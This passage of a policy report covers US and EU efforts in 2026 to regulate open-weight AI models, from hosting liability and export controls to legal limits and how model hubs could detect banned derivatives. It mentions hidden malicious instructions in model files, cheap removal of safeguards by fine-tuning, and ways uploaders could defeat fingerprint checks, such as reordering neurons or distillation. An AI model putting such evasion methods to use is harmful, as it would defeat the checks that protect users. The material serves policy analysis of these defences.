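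Thresholds based on computing also become less useful as training methods improve. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using about 1.4 × 10²⁵. They would still have to notify the EU but would no longer be covered in New York. McKernon and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds continually. Lowering a threshold to cover the same abilities would also bring in more developers, including smaller companies less able to handle the paperwork.

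Derivative models are harder to fit into any of these systems. The model families in the 2024 design work well when a developer updates its own model, because the same company can report each new version. It is unclear, as it is in China, whether a fine-tune made by someone else can share the original model's registration. If each of these fine-tunes needs its own registration, thousands of hobbyists would have to register, and many would be hard to trace.

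A registry could let a quantized copy share the original model's entry if someone had reproduced the copy exactly from the original, and require a new entry for a fine-tuned model only if it was offered as a commercial service. Businesses such as Cursor would then have to name the model they started from, and an auditor could check the claim against the weights. Hobbyists could still share their models without registering them, but so could anyone who had fine-tuned a model to remove its safeguards.

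## The 2026 American debate over liability for hosting open weights

On 27 July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a later model than the one behind Cursor's Composer 2. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model so far, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Officials in Washington were already arguing about whether American companies should host Chinese models. One idea was to make hosts liable for the models, which would give hosts a financial reason to run checks that the registries in New York and the EU don't require of them.

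### What officials considered

A week before the release, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described an executive order that the White House had considered. It would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) dates the idea to 2025, before Kimi K3.

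Officials who wanted light regulation had blocked the order and several similar plans. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. It had also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. By July 2026 some of the officials who opposed these plans had left, and supporters had a new argument in Kimi K3.

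The government never published a draft of the order, so it is unclear what "host" would have meant. An inference host could reasonably promise to keep its customers' data secure, but a hub has no control over the computers that run its files. It is also unclear whether an American company's fine-tune of a Chinese model would have counted as Chinese.

The kind of liability matters as much as the definition. Under strict liability, a host pays for a breach however carefully it checked the model. Suppose a host estimates a one-in-a-million chance that a model will cause a breach costing $100 million. The expected cost is $100, which is more than most free models will earn the host, so a cautious host would delete the model. Under a fault-based rule, the host could defend itself by showing that it ran reasonable checks, and a court would have to decide which checks were reasonable.

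In *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) argued in April for giving hosts more responsibility. He points out that no American regulation makes anyone liable for distributing a poisoned model. In July 2025, Pillar Security showed how to hide malicious instructions in a common type of model file, and Hugging Face declined to treat this as a security problem. Fedasiuk suggests that the Commerce Department require hubs to document where models come from and scan them for known signs of poisoning. He would also let American cloud companies distribute only models that reach a minimum score on standard safety tests, in effect an allowlist.

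However, Fedasiuk opposes a general ban on Chinese models. He expects it would be unenforceable and would cover thousands of derivatives whose makers have no connection to the Chinese state. He also accepts that liability would drive the most skilled attackers, and perhaps some ordinary developers, to foreign platforms that don't screen anything. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, similarly warned that scaring off the biggest cloud companies would "just drive startups to sketchier providers", in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

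### The industry letter and Anthropic's alternative

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, helped write the letter and argued in a post sharing it that open models improve security and let every country and company build on AI.

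Many of the signatories also have money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later, although the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models. The Times also reported that the White House preferred banning particular models to banning them all. A hub could enforce a ban on particular models more easily than a blanket ban, because it would know which weights to compare with each upload.

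Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded that his company had never called for a ban on open weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed, as well as chip export controls and action against large-scale distillation. Anthropic competes with developers of cheap open models, so it has a commercial interest too.

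Mandatory testing would work best on a developer that cooperates before release, because the developer could submit the weights and the government could record their hash along with the result. A foreign developer might publish without submitting the weights, and the government would then have to test a file that people had already copied. In either case, hosts would still need to recognise derivatives of a model that failed.

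The White House didn't adopt Amodei's proposal. On 4 August officials told the leading American companies that the government's new voluntary testing programme would leave out open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Limits on the use of Chinese models were being negotiated separately.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

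By early December the government had not issued a hosting-liability order. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November Reuters report in Hindustan Times, says that officials had stopped short of restricting Chinese AI companies. They were considering a milder rule that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models.

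The restrictions already in force cover what the government buys. In October the Department of Homeland Security published an order excluding DeepSeek from the systems of civilian federal agencies. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026), a partisan commentary, says the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which it takes to include fine-tuned and distilled models. It also says a Senate version of the annual defence bill would extend the Pentagon's DeepSeek ban to ten more Chinese companies and to derivatives of their models.

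A purchasing rule can cover distilled models because it doesn't depend on a test of the weights. The supplier has to say where its model came from, and the government can cancel the contract or go to court if the answer is false.

The congressional investigation that began with letters to Cursor's maker and Airbnb ended on 20 November. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress is paying about $5 billion to remove from American networks. They warned that the models would be harder to remove, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. Their recommendations include removing Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US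 systems*.

Congress is also considering broader proposals. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would override state AI laws, which could include New York's registration requirement. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes another bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Democrats won both houses in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and their plans for AI were still unclear a month later.

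### What export controls could reach

Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, ran several articles that autumn on whether the government could restrict open weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints.

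The most obvious time to restrict a model is before its weights are published. The June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 worked because the company had never published the weights. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access and couldn't verify each user's nationality, so it disabled the model for everyone.

Export controls are less useful against Kimi K3, which entered the United States from abroad. Officials could put its developer, Moonshot, on the Entity List. Axios reports that this would effectively cut off American access without a licence, but the example of Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, suggests that open weights would remain available. Zhipu is already on the list, and the House Homeland Security Committee notes that the weights of its newest model are publicly available. A listing makes it harder for American companies to do business with the developer,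 but it doesn't take published weights offline.

Federal regulations also directly controlled weights until recently. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models, and it covered foreign models trained in facilities built around American chips. According to the National Law Review, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule but left the text in place. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that a new rule of 16 November 2026 formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

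The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s provide. Data centres have to investigate who owns their customers, but the reported duties don't include checking which weights those customers load.

### What a ban would involve

*Where the Weight Lies* (2026), by Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Sharma, examines what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Lawmakers would first have to choose which act to prohibit: publishing the weights, storing them on a hub, running them for customers or using them on a private machine. American law has little hold over Moonshot's decision to publish, and inspectors can't visit every private machine. Hubs and inference hosts are much easier to regulate, which explains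 the interest in making them liable.

Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. She notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. She would limit lists of prohibited products to government purchases and would inspect open and closed models alike.

One possible obstacle is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections anyway. Researchers publish weights to share their work, and American courts have given some protection to computer code. But nobody can read billions of weights as a message, and people mostly use them to run a model.

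American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set conditions for such laws. The censor had a short fixed period to approve a film or ask a court to stop it. The censor had to prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. A licensing law for weights that followed these rules might give the regulator 30 days to approve a release or ask a judge to block it, which is little time to test a large model. The regulator would also need evidence of danger, and could not refuse a licence merely because it hadn't finished its tests.

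In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court reasoned that under such a law, booksellers would sell only the books they had inspected. If weights are speech, a hub could make the same argument against strict liability for the weights it hosts. A rule that held the hub liable only when it ignored a warning or skipped a reasonable check would be easier to defend.

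### Five uploads to a hub

Suppose Congress passes a fault-based law of this kind. It bans one open-weight model with seven billion weights and all its derivatives, and the authorities give every hub a copy of the weights for comparison. A hub then receives five uploads, and none of the uploaders names a parent model.

1. The hub can recognise an exact copy by its hash, which takes about 15 seconds for a 15 GB file at 1 GB per second and has practically no chance of a false match.
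2. A re-quantized copy has a new hash, but a two-minute comparison of sampled weights, like modelDNA's, is very likely to recognise it if the program can read the format. The tests so far can't rule out false matches for nearly 2.8 per cent of unrelated models.
3. The same comparison should recognise a fine-tune in the same time and with the same risk of a false match, though it could miss as many as one in five.
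4. If someone has reordered the neurons in a copy, Thakur and Khoury's score can still recognise it with about a second of calculation on a GPU, once the hub has loaded the whole file. The chance of a false match is poorly known, because they tested only seven unrelated public models of this size.
5. No comparison of weights can recognise a distilled student that started from random weights, so the hub will miss it however much it spends. A test of the student's answers might show a resemblance, but it could also flag an innocent model trained on similar data.

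The fourth upload is a bigger problem than its small cost suggests, because the hub wouldn't know which files needed the slower test and would have to run it on every upload of a suitable size. An uploader who rearranged more than the feed-forward blocks might defeat that test too, and then the hub would have to run each model on Tang and colleagues' secret prompts.

False matches are the larger expense. At the 2.8 per cent rate, 100,000 uploads a month would produce 2,800 mistaken flags. If each flag took an hour to review, a hub would need about 18 full-time reviewers. If the denylist held ten unrelated models and their errors were independent, the hub could wrongly flag a quarter of innocent uploads. The true rate may be far lower, but a hub facing liability would have to plan for 2.8 per cent until someone ran a larger test.

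The share of flags that are correct depends on how many uploads the ban covers. If 100 of the month's uploads came from the banned model and the hub caught them all, only about one flag in 29 would be correct at the 2.8 per cent rate. If the ban covered all Chinese models, most flags would be correct, because Alibaba's Qwen family alone is the base of about 40 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review. But many of the flagged models would be versions of Qwen that American students and companies had fine-tuned for ordinary purposes. The hub would make fewer mistakes about models' origins but remove far more harmless models.

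### The same uploads under an allowlist

If the hub were allowed to carry only approved models, it would reject all five uploads by checking their hashes. The check would take seconds and would almost never let an unapproved file through.

The burden would fall on everyone whose model had no approval. Hugging Face has more than three million models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*. Nvidia, which has gone furthest in signing models, has published just over 500 there. Even if all of those were signed and the authorities accepted the signatures as approval, they would make up about one model in 6,000. Reviewing 100,000 new uploads a month, at an hour each, would take more than 600 full-time staff. A biologist who had fine-tuned a small model to sort birdsong recordings would have to wait for approval or give up on sharing it.

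An exemption for small models would shorten the queue, and a hub could apply it by reading the file header. But the banned model in this example has only seven billion weights and would probably qualify.

Allowlists are more practical for companies that run a limited number of models. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the House committees it checks model files against cryptographic hashes and accepts only secure file formats. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since DoorDash approved it.

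An inference host could do the same for the models in its own catalogue. Kimi K3's licence may help regulators find the largest hosts because, according to Sharma, it requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Those hosts would find it hard to deny knowing which model they were running. Liability therefore suits inference hosts better than hubs, at least for models the hosts choose themselves. When customers bring their own weights, the host faces the same five uploads as a hub.

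### Copies that hubs can't reach

Qwen models have passed a billion downloads. Many of those are repeat downloads by automated systems, so the number of separate copies is much smaller, but a single copy can be used to make more. Fedasiuk says DeepSeek and Qwen are available from dozens of other sites. If an American hub deleted every Chinese model it holds, users could still get them from a foreign hub such as ModelScope or from each other.

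Even the largest models are fairly easy to share. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 would be about 1.4 TB, which fits on a single hard disk. Two people with one-gigabit-per-second connections could transfer it in a little over three hours without a hub.

Running Kimi K3 is much harder than copying it. Just holding the weights in memory would take at least 18 H100s, which have 80 GB each. Most people who want to use the model must therefore pay an inference host, so liability for hosts could restrict their access considerably. A well-equipped company could still run it privately, and 18 chips are far below the November rule's threshold of about 750.

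Nobody can measure private use well. Uren cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, showing that 60 per cent of its American traffic in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure leaves out companies that run the weights on their own machines. People can also make dangerous changes to a model in private. The House Homeland Security Committee says a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model, and someone who did that for their own use would have no reason to upload the result.

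### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia may soon own both the largest Western hub and the best-developed system for signing models. It agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, but the deal had not closed by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved.

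There is no sign that the deal has changed how Hugging Face signs or checks models. In his announcement, quoted in *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026), Huang says that Nvidia can help improve the site's safety and model evaluation, but the published pledges don't mention signatures or tests of a model's origin. Nvidia already signs everything in its own catalogue, so it would have the experience to offer the same service on Hugging Face.

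Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open and won't favour Nvidia's chips. But if liability led Hugging Face to refuse models that failed a check, Nvidia would be checking its competitors' models while publishing hundreds of its own. The Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.
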